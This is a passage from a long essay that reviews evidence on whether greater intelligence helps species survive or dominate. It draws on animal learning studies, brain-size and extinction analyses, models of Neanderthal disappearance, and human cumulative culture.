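Laboratory animals are fed and protected from predators, so learning the wrong thing rarely harms them. In *The quick are the dead*, Madden, Langley and colleagues (2018) raised pheasant chicks in captivity, tested their learning, and then released them on a farm in Devon. Each chick first learned where to find a mealworm, for example in wells with a blue border rather than a green one. The researchers then switched the rule to see how fast the chick would learn the new one. Psychologists call this reversal learning and often treat it as a measure of mental flexibility.

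The birds went into an open-topped pen at ten weeks old and could leave at any time. Sixty days later, 78 of the 154 birds were dead, many of them probably killed by foxes. The survivors had been about 30% slower at reversal learning than the birds that died. When the researchers analyzed the two years of the experiment separately, the effect was similar in size in both years but statistically significant only in 2014, so it may be fairly weak.

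Quick reversers had been more exploratory as chicks, which suggests that they wandered off and met more foxes. But exploration scores did not predict survival, so this is probably not the whole explanation. Madden and colleagues also suggest that inflexibility may have been useful in itself. The farm's feeders were full of grain and stayed in the same places, so a bird that kept returning to one had little to gain from trying anything else. It would also learn the nearby hiding places.

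The effect of learning the original rule quickly, by contrast, depended on body weight. Fast learners were more likely than slow learners to survive among heavy birds, but less likely among light ones. This may be because large, dominant birds can hold on to a good feeding place once they have learned about it. If so, the value of learning depended on whether a bird was strong enough to use what it learned.

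Most studies of this kind have found the opposite. Madden and colleagues list ant colonies that gathered more food when their members learned routes quickly, striped mice that were more likely to survive to the breeding season if they escaped mazes quickly, and female magpies whose test scores correlated with breeding success. The pheasants are an exception to a pattern that mostly supports the weak version, but they show that a mental ability can be harmful when the environment is stable and trying new things is dangerous.

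### Extinction among mammals

Comparisons between species cover far more animals, but their results seem to conflict. Eric Abelson, then at Stanford University, compared relative brain size in several hundred living mammals with their conservation status. According to Stanford News' *Brain size might put mammals at extinction risk, Stanford research shows*, species with larger brains for their bodies were more likely to be endangered, and small mammals with large brains fared worst. Abelson suggested that an animal whose brain needs a lot of energy may suffer more when food runs short. He also suggested that intelligence may not help any animal with some problems, such as polluted water.

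Gonzalez-Voyer and colleagues examined the link between brain size and extinction risk in 474 mammal species. They used path analysis, which tests how well different diagrams of cause and effect fit the data. In the diagrams that fitted best, larger brains went with longer pregnancies, later weaning and smaller litters, and the first two of these went with a higher risk of extinction. The researchers detected no other effect of brain size on that risk. They criticize Abelson for leaving out such traits, because his method could not show whether the handicap was the large brain itself or only the slow breeding that comes with it.

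Among primates, by contrast, larger-brained species were more endangered even after Gonzalez-Voyer and colleagues controlled for pregnancy, weaning and population density. They don't offer a specific explanation. People may hunt or trade some of these species more heavily, or clear the particular forests where they live, in which case brain size would not be the cause.

Evidence from a longer period shows the opposite. *Small brains predisposed Late Quaternary mammals to extinction* (Dembitzer, Castiglione and colleagues, 2022) examines extinctions between about 115,000 and 500 years ago, when climates changed sharply and humans spread across the globe. It compares the volume of the brain cavity in 291 living mammal species and 50 extinct ones. Surviving species had brains 83% larger on average than extinct species of the same body size.

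Much of that gap reflects ancestry, because giant ground sloths, the armoured glyptodons and the largest marsupials all came from small-brained groups that lost almost all their large members. The gap fell to 53% when Dembitzer and colleagues allowed for differences between the main groups of mammals, and to 14% when they corrected for the whole family tree. The 14% figure is the best guide to the effect of a larger brain among otherwise similar animals. Brain size still improved the researchers' predictions of which species survived, although body size mattered more. For example, the small-brained American mastodon died out, while the larger-brained African and Asian elephants survived.

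### Invaders and young primates

Animals that people carry to new places provide another test, because they suddenly face unfamiliar food and predators. Amiel, Tingley and Shine (2011), in *Smart Moves*, analyzed 561 introductions of amphibians and reptiles, allowing for how often people had tried to introduce animals to each area. Species with larger brains for their bodies were more likely to establish themselves in six of the world's seven major biological regions, but in three of those six the effect was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Earlier researchers had found the same pattern in birds and mammals.

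In the seventh region, Australasia, smaller-brained species did better. Amiel and colleagues suggest that food is so scarce there that the energy a large brain uses outweighs its benefits. If they are right, a large brain can help or hinder an animal depending on how much food is available.

Parrots in the United States do not fit the general pattern. *Patterns and Factors Influencing Parrot (Order: Psittaciformes) Success in Establishing Thriving Naturalized Populations* (Dickinson, Young and colleagues, 2023) reports that birdwatchers had seen 73 parrot species in the wild there, mostly escaped pets and their descendants. About a third of the species had established breeding populations. Relative brain size did not predict which ones, and only the time since a species first arrived did. Dickinson and colleagues call their analysis cursory because it leaves out local temperature, reproductive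 rate and the number of birds released. Parrots also have unusually large brains as a group, so comparing them with each other reveals little about whether they do better than less intelligent birds.

Song and van Schaik found that higher survival among the young can offset the slow breeding of large-brained primates. They used long-term records from wild populations of 18 primate species. In species with larger brains for their body size, a larger share of females survived to breeding age, even though they took longer to reach it. The advantage was already visible in the first year of life, when infants can do little for themselves, so Song and van Schaik attribute it to parents protecting and feeding their young more effectively.

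The paper also considers whether slow breeding, rather than a large brain, could explain both results. A mother who breeds slowly can put more effort into staying alive, and her infants are more likely to survive if she does. With only eighteen species, it is hard to separate two explanations that predict nearly the same thing.

### Type of threat and speed of change

Some of these conflicts come from differences in statistical method. Abelson measured the overall association between brain size and endangerment, while Gonzalez-Voyer and colleagues used a path analysis to separate the effect of slow breeding from any other effect of the brain, so the two results are compatible. The path analysis doesn't rule out a benefit from large brains, because its estimate of the direct effect was so imprecise that it could have missed a moderate one. Among the 228 species that people hunt or harvest,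 the estimated effect of larger brains was protective once slow breeding was accounted for, although chance could easily explain that.

Dembitzer and colleagues did not separate out slow breeding either, so their result is also a net effect that includes the drawbacks of a large brain. The same statistical explanation therefore cannot account for the difference between extinct and living mammals. On balance, large brains helped mammals in the past but seem to harm them today, so something about the animals or the threats they face must differ.

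The most likely difference is in how people kill animals and how fast. Early human hunters had simple weapons, and climates mostly changed over centuries or longer. An animal that learned to avoid people, or remembered where to find water in a dry year, had time to benefit. Modern hunting and farming can empty a region of animals within a few generations, and knowing that people are dangerous is less useful against a rifle or a bulldozer. Gonzalez-Voyer and colleagues argue that a species under this kind of pressure must replace its losses quickly, which large-brained mammals cannot do.

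Suppose females of two species each raise one daughter to adulthood on average, so both populations are stable. A small-brained female has ten daughters, of whom one in ten survives. A large-brained female has two, of whom one in two survives, because her species looks after its young well. Hunters then kill enough adults to halve the average number of daughters per female in each species. The small-brained population can become stable again if the survival rate of its young rises from 10% to 20%, which is plausible because fewer animals now compete for food, but the large-brained population would need all its young to survive.

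This would also explain how large-brained primates can be better at raising young and still be more endangered. Song and van Schaik chose populations that nobody hunts or feeds, in largely undisturbed habitats, so they measured what a large brain does under the conditions in which it evolved. The conservation data reflect what happens once people interfere. Gonzalez-Voyer and colleagues note that large brains apparently do not increase the risk of extinction in birds. They suggest this is because adults other than the mother help feed the chicks, so a larger brain need not mean fewer young.

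The explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it properly. Gonzalez-Voyer and colleagues divided their species by type of threat. Among hunted species, slower breeders were at greater risk of extinction, as the explanation predicts. But habitat loss was the main problem for only 40 species, 11 of them threatened, and the researchers found no clear pattern in so small a group. Part of the conflict may also have a simpler cause. The earlier extinctions removed many large, small-brained mammals, so the modern data lack species that might have made small brains look worse.

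Most of the modern danger to animals like chimpanzees comes from people, such as loggers, who have even larger brains. Someone who believes that intelligence wins could therefore count this as another victory for the more intelligent side. The evidence counts more strongly against the middle version of the claim, because when other mammals compete to survive, a larger brain often fails to make up for an ordinary disadvantage like having few young. Rats and mice, for example, live alongside people far more successfully than apes do.

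### How far brain size measures intelligence

Nearly all the comparisons between species use brain size as a stand-in for intelligence. This has some basis, since species with relatively larger brains invent new behaviours and use tools more often. The guppies offer a more direct test, but the results are mixed. Healy and Rowe disputed that the number test showed better learning in large-brained females, and Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues defended their interpretation in *The benefit of evolving a larger brain* (2013). In *A larger brain confers a benefit in a spatial mate search learning task* (2014), Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues reported that large-brained males learned their way through a maze to a female faster than small-brained males. But *Brain size does not predict learning strategies in a serial reversal learning test* reports that, among 96 females given a task in which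 the correct choice kept switching, those with larger brains did not use different learning strategies. The large-brained lines had 11.9% more neurons than the small-brained lines, so extra neurons do not seem to improve every kind of learning.

Brains can also improve without growing. Liefting and colleagues found no difference in brain size between their quick-learning wasps and ordinary ones. Parrot brains have almost twice the neuron density of mammal brains of similar size, so comparing them by weight would underrate the parrot. Much of any brain also deals with the senses and movement. Amiel and colleagues point out that a larger brain might help a lizard settle in a new country through sharper eyesight or better coordination rather than cleverer decisions.

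Brain size is a better guide to the drawbacks of intelligence than to its benefits. Brain tissue uses energy whether or not it makes an animal smarter, so researchers can detect the energy demand fairly reliably, but they can detect the benefit only to the extent that larger brains make animals smarter. Studies based on brain size may therefore underestimate how useful intelligence is. Brain size is even less helpful for comparing modern humans with Neanderthals, whose brains were about as large.

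## Why Neanderthals disappeared and modern humans did not

Neanderthals were the last close rivals of modern humans (*Homo sapiens*) in Europe. They lived there and in western Asia from at least 430,000 years ago and disappeared about 40,000 years ago, within several thousand years of modern humans settling Europe. People often cite their disappearance as the clearest example of a more intelligent species displacing a less intelligent one.

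Researchers know that modern humans survived and Neanderthals did not, but they don't know which population was more intelligent. Inferring the difference in intelligence from the outcome would make the argument circular. Testing the weak version of the claim therefore requires independent evidence about Neanderthal minds, and some reason to think that chance, population size or climate would not have produced the same result. With that evidence, the comparison seems a good test, because the two populations were close relatives with brains of about the same volume and hunted much the same animals.

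### How long the two populations overlapped

How long Neanderthals and modern humans overlapped matters because luck can explain a slow replacement more easily than a fast one. Neanderthals disappeared about 5,000 years after modern humans arrived in Europe, according to Stanford News (2016). Kolodny and Feldman (2017), in *A parsimonious neutral model suggests Neanderthal replacement was determined by migration*, count 10,000 to 15,000 years because they include the Levant, the land along the eastern Mediterranean.

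The dates are uncertain because bones this old retain so little of their original radiocarbon that slight contamination can make them look thousands of years too young. *Archaeogenetic insights into the demographic history of Late Neanderthals* (Fotiadou, Pedersen and colleagues, 2026) suggests that this happened with several bones from the Belgian cave of Goyet, including a varnished one. Some Neanderthals may also have survived longer than the rest. *Regional impacts of climate change and its relevance to human evolution* describes them living in southern Iberia, which modern humans had not yet colonised, until perhaps 36,000 years ago.

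Neanderthals and modern humans also had children together. *Neandertal Demise* (Villa and Roebroeks, 2014) cites an estimate that 1.5% to 2.1% of the DNA of people outside Africa comes from Neanderthals. In that limited sense the Neanderthals did not die out, although nobody with their distinctive anatomy has lived for tens of thousands of years.

### Evidence about Neanderthal minds

Neanderthal skulls were long and low, while modern human skulls are rounder, so their brains had different proportions. In 2018 Takanori Kochiyama and colleagues reconstructed the brains of four Neanderthals and four early modern humans from their skulls and found that the modern humans had a relatively larger cerebellum, which helps with movement, language and memory. Living people with a larger cerebellum tend to score somewhat better on mental tests. But a weak correlation within one species is poor evidence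 about the difference between two species, and the study used only eight skulls.

The gene TKTL1 is another candidate. The usual modern human version differs from the Neanderthal version by one amino acid in the protein it encodes. In 2022 Anneline Pinson, Wieland Huttner and colleagues reported that the modern version produced more of a type of neuron-forming stem cell in the brains of mouse and ferret embryos. When the researchers gave human brain tissue in the laboratory the Neanderthal version, it made fewer neurons. They concluded that modern humans probably had more neurons in the frontal part of the brain than Neanderthals did. Other researchers replied that some living people carry the Neanderthal version, with no known effect on how well they think. The guppy experiments also showed that extra neurons do not guarantee better learning.

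Most of the argument has been about objects such as beads, pigments and art, which archaeologists long treated as signs of symbolic thought and believed only modern humans made. In *Neanderthals as familiar strangers and the human spark*, Peeters and Zwart (2020) describe how beads and shell ornaments came to look like the only traceable advantage modern humans had left, until researchers attributed pierced and ochre-stained shells to Neanderthals too. They argue that specialists keep searching for a decisive difference because they want humans to be unique. Peeters and Zwart may be right about the motive, but it has no bearing on whether such a difference existed.

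In the most systematic archaeological review of the question, Villa and Roebroeks examined eleven explanations for the Neanderthals' disappearance. Nine were advantages of modern humans, such as full language, greater inventiveness, better weapons, a broader diet or wider social networks. The other two were a cold climate and a volcanic eruption. They compared Neanderthals only with modern humans who lived at the same time, between 200,000 and 40,000 years ago. Earlier writers had often used the later cave art and tools of Europe as their standard, but the lack of later inventions doesn't show that Neanderthals were less intelligent.

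Neanderthals were making pitch from birch bark 200,000 years ago, by heating the bark to between 340°C and 400°C while keeping air away from it. One lump from Germany still bears a fingerprint and the imprints of the stone tool and its wooden handle. Modern humans in South Africa later attached stone points to handles with a mixture of plant gum, beeswax and ochre. Some researchers took this as proof of abstract reasoning because the glue had to be dried carefully over a fire, but Neanderthal pitch also required careful heating. Neanderthals also ate birds, rabbits, plants and seafood as well as large game, and they used pigments and eagle claws before modern humans reached western Europe.

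Villa and Roebroeks found no support in the archaeological record for the idea that Neanderthals were inferior to modern humans. This doesn't show that the two were equally intelligent, because stone and bone preserve very little of how people talked or planned. One of their examples has also become doubtful. They credited Neanderthals with small blades from Mandrin cave in southern France, but in 2022 Ludovic Slimak and colleagues attributed the layer with small blades and points to modern humans, partly because it contained a modern human child's tooth. Still, most of the specific evidence for Neanderthal inferiority has not held up, and the remaining evidence, from skulls and genes, is indirect.

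### Replacement by chance

Kolodny and Feldman asked whether modern humans needed any advantage to replace Neanderthals. They built a model of neutral drift, in which the shares of two populations change only through chance deaths, births and migration.

The model has two regions, Africa and Europe (including the Levant), each with room for a fixed number of hunter-gatherer bands. At the start, all the African bands are modern humans and all the European bands are Neanderthals. At every step, one randomly chosen band dies out and a copy of another band from the same region takes over its territory. Species affects neither which band dies out nor which one replaces it. Occasionally a band in Africa sends an offshoot to Europe, which settles if it happens to fill a vacant territory and otherwise dies out.

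Most of the newcomers' lines die out even after settling. If Europe has room for *N* bands and none has an advantage, the descendants of one band will eventually hold every territory by chance alone, and each band has a 1/*N* chance of being that ancestor. With 100 bands in Europe, a single band of newcomers has a 1% chance of eventually taking over the continent. But newcomers keep arriving, and if 100 bands settled one after another, each with an independent 1% chance, the probability that at least one line took over would be about 63%. If 300 settled, it would be about 95%.

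Whenever modern humans died out in Europe, more could arrive from Africa, but if the last Neanderthal band died, nobody could replace it. Kolodny and Feldman's model therefore always ends with modern humans in control of Europe when migration runs only from Africa to Europe, even if very few people migrate. They also modelled Neanderthals migrating to Africa, although there is no evidence that this happened. The odds then depended roughly on the square of the ratio between the two populations. If Africa held ten times as many bands as Europe and each band was equally likely to send out migrants, the odds in favour of modern humans would be a little under 100 to 1.

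If migration goes only one way, modern humans are certain to replace Neanderthals eventually, so the test is whether chance could have done it quickly enough. Kolodny and Feldman ran 500 simulations for each possible number of European bands and measured how long both species were common. They would reject the neutral model if the actual overlap, which they took to be 12,000 years in the main test, was as short as the overlaps in the fastest 5% of simulations. If Europe supported 5,000 people in 100 bands of 50, they would reject the model only if the average territory changed hands less than about once in 500 years. For comparison, they cite traditional societies in which 2% to 30% of groups are replaced in each 25-year generation, which means a given territory changes hands about once every 80 to 1,250 years.

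A shorter overlap makes the neutral explanation less plausible. By a rough rescaling of Kolodny and Feldman's result, an overlap of 5,000 years would require the 100 territories to change hands about every 200 years, which is still within the range for traditional societies. With 500 bands, the interval would have to be about 40 years, which is well outside that range. When Kolodny and Feldman consider larger populations of 50,000 or 70,000 people, they also assume groups of 500 or 1,000, which keeps the number of groups low. Pure chance is therefore a plausible explanation unless there were many independent groups and the overlap was short.

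Kolodny and Feldman think it highly likely that differences between the two species affected their survival, and they offer their model as a baseline that any explanation based on one species' advantage should have to outperform. They also point out that chance overwhelms small advantages in small populations. An advantage of one in ten thousand would have made almost no difference, and even a 1% advantage might not have mattered where only a few hundred people were in contact. Neanderthals could therefore have been slightly better competitors and still have died out.

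The model assumes that modern humans kept arriving from a large African population and that Neanderthals never went the other way, but it does not explain why. Geography may be enough to explain this, since Africa is large and did not freeze. But if modern humans were numerous or mobile because they were better at finding food, the model's assumptions already include an advantage over Neanderthals.

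### Models that require an advantage

Axel Timmermann reached a very different result in *Quantifying the potential causes of Neanderthal extinction* (2020). He simulated both populations spreading, competing and interbreeding as climate and vegetation changed. Abrupt climate swings mattered in some regions, particularly northern Europe, but did not cause the extinction as a whole. The Neanderthals disappeared realistically only when he made modern humans considerably better at using scarce food. In a statement from his institute, the IBS Center for Climate Physics, he called their disappearance the first major extinction that our species caused.

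The two models disagree partly because they treat chance differently. Timmermann calculates how average population densities change, so nothing in his model makes two evenly matched populations diverge. Kolodny and Feldman track separate bands, any of which can die out by chance. Which approach is more realistic depends on how many independent groups there were, which nobody knows.

*Neanderthal Extinction by Competitive Exclusion* (Banks, d'Errico and colleagues, 2008) argued for competition by trying to rule out climate as the cause. In competitive exclusion, one of two populations that depend on the same limited resources disappears. The researchers used dated archaeological sites and climate simulations to estimate which conditions each population could live in. They identified the conditions Neanderthals used during a very cold period about 40,000 years ago, then looked for the same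 conditions in the milder period that followed. Neanderthals should have been able to spread out again, but their sites from that time lie only near the Mediterranean, while modern humans were expanding across central and southern Europe. The researchers concluded that competition had kept the Neanderthals out.

The reasoning is good, but it relies on nine Neanderthal sites from the cold period and five from the milder one. Most researchers now think Neanderthals had disappeared before the milder period began about 38,600 years ago, so some of those five sites may be older than they seemed. Even if competition was the cause, the study does not identify what made modern humans better competitors.

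A considerable advantage in using scarce food could come from greater intelligence. It could also come from better equipment, larger networks of people who shared food, or lighter bodies that needed less of it. Gilpin, Feldman and Aoki (2016), in *An ecocultural model predicts Neanderthal extinction through competition with modern humans*, showed that culture alone might be enough. (Marcus Feldman also co-wrote the neutral model a year later.) They started from the Lotka-Volterra equations, which ecologists use to describe competition. In these equations a population's growth slows as its own numbers and its rival's numbers approach the limit that the land can support:

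dN₁/dt = r₁N₁ (1 − (N₁ + bN₂)/K₁)

Here N₁ and N₂ are the sizes of the two populations, r₁ is the first population's growth rate when it has plenty of room, and b measures how much each member of the second population slows the first's growth. K₁ is the number of people the land can support. Gilpin and colleagues let this limit rise with a population's level of culture, which in turn rises with the number of people. A small lead can then grow, because better techniques support more people and more people develop better techniques. With a large enough cultural lead, a small group of modern humans could displace a larger Neanderthal population even if the two species had equal mental abilities.

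As *Model suggests Neanderthal extinction occurred due to human cultural superiority* (2016) points out, this explanation leaves it unclear why Neanderthals would not have copied the better techniques. Perhaps the groups met too rarely, or perhaps Neanderthals were worse at learning from others, in which case intelligence would still be part of the explanation. Some Neanderthals in France made ornaments and bone tools at about the time modern humans arrived, but archaeologists disagree about whether they copied these from modern humans or invented them.

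Villa and Roebroeks offer a historical comparison that makes the cultural explanation easier to believe. About 7,500 years ago, farmers from the Near East spread through Europe and displaced most of the hunter-gatherers there, although the two groups coexisted for thousands of years in the north-west and some hunter-gatherers took up farming. The farmers could feed more people from the same land. Nobody attributes the replacement to greater intelligence, because both groups were modern humans.

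### Small populations and harmful genes

Neanderthals may have been vulnerable to extinction even without competitors, because there were so few of them. Estimates of their total population range from about 5,000 to 70,000. *Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity* (Vaesen, Scherjon and colleagues, 2019) modelled three dangers to small populations. Relatives have children together, which makes harmful genes more likely to take effect. People in scattered groups struggle to find mates, which is one of the problems biologists call Allee effects. And a few years with unlucky deaths or too few girls born can wipe out a small group. The researchers concluded that these dangers might have been enough to cause the Neanderthals' extinction, even if they had been identical to modern humans in intelligence and culture and had never met them.

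This explanation cannot by itself account for the timing. Neanderthals had already survived for hundreds of thousands of years, apparently in small numbers, but they disappeared soon after modern humans arrived.

Climate also doesn't explain very well what triggered the disappearance. Degioanni, Cabut and colleagues (2025), in *Climate change in Europe between 90 and 50 kyr BP*, used 123 Neanderthal sites to map where conditions suited Neanderthals before modern humans settled in Europe. Highly suitable land grew from 2.2% of the study region to more than 3% between 90,000 and 50,000 years ago. For the Neanderthals' final period, the simulations in *Pathways at the Iberian crossroads* (2025) suggest that severe cold spells greatly reduced the Iberian population but would have wiped it out only if it was already fragile.

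Ancient DNA counts against the idea that Neanderthals were slowly deteriorating genetically before modern humans arrived. *Skeletal Anomalies in The Neandertal Family of El Sidrón (Spain)* had used deformities in the bones of one group to argue that inbreeding contributed to the extinction. For *Genetic diversity of late Neanderthals in northwestern Europe*, Bossoms Mesa, Essel and colleagues (2026) obtained DNA from 27 late Neanderthals in Belgium and France, including a high-quality genome from a woman at Goyet. Her genome lacks the long identical stretches that appear when close relatives have children. The researchers also compared early and late Neanderthals on three measures of harmful mutations and found no significant rise in any of them. There are only five high-quality Neanderthal genomes, so a modest rise could have escaped notice.

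Neanderthals could still have declined suddenly. Fotiadou and colleagues studied mitochondrial DNA, which people inherit only from their mothers. All but two of the 22 late Neanderthals with usable sequences belonged to a single maternal line that began to branch about 65,000 years ago, probably in south-western France. Neanderthals seem to have retreated there during a harsh glacial period and then spread across Europe again. Between about 44,500 and 42,000 years ago, the number of breeding females apparently fell sharply. Such a rapid fall would have left little time for harmful mutations to build up, so the two DNA studies are compatible.

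Neanderthals recovered from the first decline, when there were few or no modern humans in Europe, but not from the second, when modern humans were spreading across it. This pattern fits competition better than internal weakness, although the estimate of the declines comes from a single, small part of the genome. If modern humans did outcompete Neanderthals, this evidence does not show whether they did so through intelligence, technique or numbers.

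Specialists tend to favour small population size as the explanation for the Neanderthals' disappearance. Vaesen, Dusseldorp and Brandt (2021), in *An emerging consensus in palaeoanthropology*, asked researchers to rate the contribution of various factors from 0 to 6. They emailed 622 people who had recently published papers mentioning Neanderthals, of whom about 29% replied, and found others through Twitter. Among the 216 people who rated at least one factor, small population size had the highest average, 4.44. Climate scored 3.20, social advantages of modern humans 3.19, inbreeding 3.12 and technological advantages 2.60. Cognitive advantages scored 2.19, higher only than advantages of body shape, at 1.51.

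Respondents' views varied widely around these averages, especially on cognition and technology. The researchers found no link between views about Neanderthals and political attitudes, although some scholars accuse each other of political bias. The low score for cognition may understate the role of intelligence in Carlsmith's broad sense, because many respondents probably counted communication and cooperation as social advantages rather than cognitive ones. Opinions are also only indirect evidence, and these predate the newer DNA results that weakened the case for inbreeding.

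If the specialists are right, the case supports the weak version much less than people usually assume. It doesn't refute the middle or strong version either, because hardly any evidence suggests that modern humans were much more intelligent than Neanderthals.

### Absorption through interbreeding

Modern humans could also have absorbed the Neanderthals without outcompeting them. In *A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution*, Amadei, Lin and Fattorini (2025) model small groups of modern humans repeatedly joining Neanderthal communities and having children with them. If newcomers make up a fraction *x* of the community each time, the Neanderthal share of its genes after *j* rounds is (1 − *x*)ʲ, which falls towards zero even if neither group has an advantage.

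Amadei and colleagues count the replacement as nearly complete when 99% of people have inherited the modern human version of a given gene from both parents, which leaves only about 0.5% of the copies Neanderthal. If newcomers make up 6.7% of the community each time, this takes about 77 rounds of arrivals, or about 11,500 years if the rounds are 150 years apart. The researchers find that newcomers making up between 0.8% and 8% of a community each time could complete the process in 10,000 to 30,000 years.

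In the model, the supply of modern humans is unlimited and the two populations mix freely. If they had mixed widely, the last Neanderthals should have had a good deal of modern human ancestry. The DNA that Bossoms Mesa and colleagues published seven months later shows no modern human ancestry from recent mixing. A child with one modern human parent inherits very long stretches of modern human DNA, which break into shorter pieces over the generations. Even after 500 generations, several pieces should still have been more than one unit long on the scale geneticists use. The longest in any of the ten Neanderthals they tested was 0.41 units. By contrast, all 13 modern humans from Eurasia whose genomes are more than 40,000 years old had Neanderthal ancestry, and four of them had a Neanderthal ancestor only four to ten generations back.

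Amadei and colleagues anticipated something like this. They suggest that people whom researchers can still identify as Neanderthals came from the few isolated groups that never mixed. But researchers now have such DNA from 16 Neanderthals who lived less than 50,000 years ago, and it would be odd if all of them came from those few groups. Part of the idea could still hold if children of mixed couples usually grew up among modern humans. Neanderthal communities would then have lost parents and children without gaining any modern human DNA. Those losses might have mattered in groups that were already small, but this process differs from dilution.

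### Earlier failures and small-brained survivors

Modern humans did not always replace Neanderthals when they met. Modern humans lived in the Levant between about 130,000 and 80,000 years ago, where they buried their dead and wore ornaments. Villa and Roebroeks note that for the next 33,000 years or so, the only human fossils from the region are Neanderthals. Amadei and colleagues report that researchers now believe those early modern human lineages died out. The child's tooth from Mandrin suggests another failure, since modern humans apparently used the cave about 54,000 years ago and Neanderthals then returned. Some modern humans who reached Europe shortly before the Neanderthals disappeared also left few or no descendants. Bossoms Mesa and colleagues list the people of Bacho Kiro in Bulgaria and Oase in Romania among the groups that contributed little ancestry to anyone alive today.

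These failures fit the neutral model well. Kolodny and Feldman point out that if modern humans had a strong advantage, they should have increased almost without interruption once they had a foothold. Under neutral drift, they would sometimes have become fairly common and then declined again. But small pioneer groups would often have failed even with a moderate advantage. Suppose a band of modern humans was 10% more likely than a Neanderthal band to fill a vacant territory. With 100 bands in Europe, the standard formula for this kind of process gives a newly settled band about a 9% chance of eventually taking over the continent. That is nine times the neutral chance, but about ten out of eleven such bands would still die out. The failures are therefore evidence against an overwhelming advantage, but they are consistent with a moderate one.

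Those who think intelligence was decisive could argue that the early pioneers were less intelligent than their successors. In 2018 Simon Neubauer and colleagues found that modern human braincases gradually became rounder and reached their present shape only between about 100,000 and 35,000 years ago, so the people in the Levant may have had somewhat different brains from people today. This argument explains the later failures in Europe less well, because they happened around or after the time when the successful migrants' ancestors were also leaving Africa.

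Other human relatives lasted a long time with much smaller brains. *Homo naledi*, whose brain was not much larger than a chimpanzee's, was living in southern Africa about 300,000 years ago, when larger-brained humans were already on the continent. On the Indonesian island of Flores, *Homo floresiensis* had a brain of about 400 cubic centimetres, less than a third the size of a modern human's. It survived until at least 60,000 years ago, and its probable ancestors had been on the island for more than 600,000 years before that. It disappeared at roughly the time modern humans reached the region, so its extinction raises the same questions as that of the Neanderthals, but there is far less evidence to answer them.

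The survival of these species shows that human relatives could persist for a very long time without a large brain. It isn't evidence of dominance, because none of them controlled its rivals. *Homo erectus*, with a brain about two-thirds the size of a modern human's, lasted nearly two million years, about six times as long as modern humans have existed. Its last known population, on Java, seems to have died out more than 100,000 years ago, probably before any modern humans arrived there.

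## Individual cleverness and accumulated culture

Modern humans settled places that no earlier human relative had reached, including Australia by 45,000 years ago and the Arctic Ocean coast by 30,000 years ago. They adapted mainly through new tools and habits, with little genetic change. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011) argue in *The cultural niche* that this was possible because people learn from each other so well that knowledge and technique build up over generations, which anthropologists call cumulative culture. They reject the popular explanation that people are clever enough to work out how to live almost anywhere. They accept that people are probably cleverer than chimpanzees, at least at planning and at reasoning about causes, but argue that nobody could discover alone everything needed to survive in even one of these habitats.

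If they are right, human dominance is poor evidence about what a single, more intelligent agent could do. The weak version of the claim could still be true, since a cleverer person might learn a tradition faster and improve it more.

### Stranded explorers and lost kayaks

In 1845 the British explorer John Franklin went looking for the Northwest Passage with two ships, a large library and enough food for three years. Ice trapped the ships off King William Island, in what is now northern Canada, and the crew eventually tried to walk out. All 129 men died, mainly of starvation and scurvy. Yet as Boyd points out in *Culture*, the island is rich in game (the name of its main harbour means "lots of fat"), and Inuit had raised families in the region for at least 700 years.

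The Netsilik, the Inuit of that area, knew a great deal that the sailors didn't. Boyd and colleagues describe parkas made from caribou killed in autumn, when the fur is the right thickness, and boots sewn with needles that made holes narrower than the thread. To catch a seal in winter, a hunter found a breathing hole under the snow and smelled it to check that a seal still used it. He laid a piece of down over the opening and waited in the dark, sometimes for hours, until the down moved. When the Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen wintered on the same island in 1903, he asked the Netsilik for lessons in sewing skin clothes, catching seals and driving dogs. His expedition survived and became the first to get all the way through the passage.

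Franklin's men had other disadvantages too. They were ill, perhaps with lead poisoning as well as scurvy, and more than a hundred of them needed feeding where the Netsilik lived in small groups. But other explorers have repeatedly had the same trouble. The handbook chapter *Cultural evolution* (2015) describes explorers who couldn't hunt, find water or make fire in places where local people had lived for centuries.

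The Polar Inuit of north-west Greenland are a better test, because they lost knowledge while their natural abilities presumably stayed the same. In the 1820s an epidemic apparently killed many of the older people, and custom required the survivors to bury the dead with their possessions. When explorers visited in the 1850s and 1860s, the group had no kayaks, bows or fish spears. They couldn't hunt caribou, and they caught few fish even though their streams were full of them. They remembered the tools but could not work out how to make them. Around 1862 migrants from Baffin Island brought the tools back. The Polar Inuit adopted them immediately, and their population, which had been shrinking, began to grow.

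These cases show that people of normal intelligence can fail for decades to reinvent something useful, even when they know it is possible. They leave open how much a far more intelligent person could have reinvented. And people did invent the kayak in the first place, though probably in many small steps.

### Apes, toddlers and faithful copying

If humans depend on culture, their most distinctive ability should be learning from others, and it should appear early. In 2007 Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged about two and a half. On tests about the physical world, such as tracking hidden rewards, comparing quantities and choosing a suitable tool, the children and the chimpanzees both got about 68% right, and the orangutans 59%. On social tests, such as following a pointing finger or copying someone's solution to a problem,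 the children got about 74% right and the apes about a third.

The result suggests that humans don't start out with a large advantage over chimpanzees in every area. Adults plainly reason about the physical world better than chimpanzees do, but the result doesn't show how much of the improvement after early childhood comes from a maturing brain and how much from teaching. The comparison also favoured the children on the social tests, because the experimenters were human.

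Children are also more willing than chimpanzees to replace a solution that works with a better one. O'Madagain and Tomasello (2022), in *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture*, describe an experiment in which chimpanzees found one way to get a reward and then watched three others use a different way. The chimpanzees kept to their own method even when the new one gave a better reward, whereas children switched. In a group that behaves like the chimpanzees, once everybody has some way of cracking nuts, a better way invented by one member won't spread and will be lost when that member dies.

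When an adult opens a puzzle box and adds some pointless steps, children copy those steps too, while chimpanzees mostly skip them and get the reward more efficiently. Outside the laboratory, though, a learner often can't tell which steps are pointless. Bitter manioc, a root crop, contains cyanide, and people make it safe by long soaking and toasting. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages* explains that small amounts of cyanide are too weak to taste but cause serious harm over the years. A cook who skipped the last steps because the food already tasted fine would slowly poison her family. In this situation a little independent reasoning is worse than none, although a chemist's knowledge would be better than either. But faithful copying also preserves harmful customs, such as the Polar Inuit practice of burying kayaks, which may have contributed to the loss of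 kayaks among them.

### Why copying alone brings no gain

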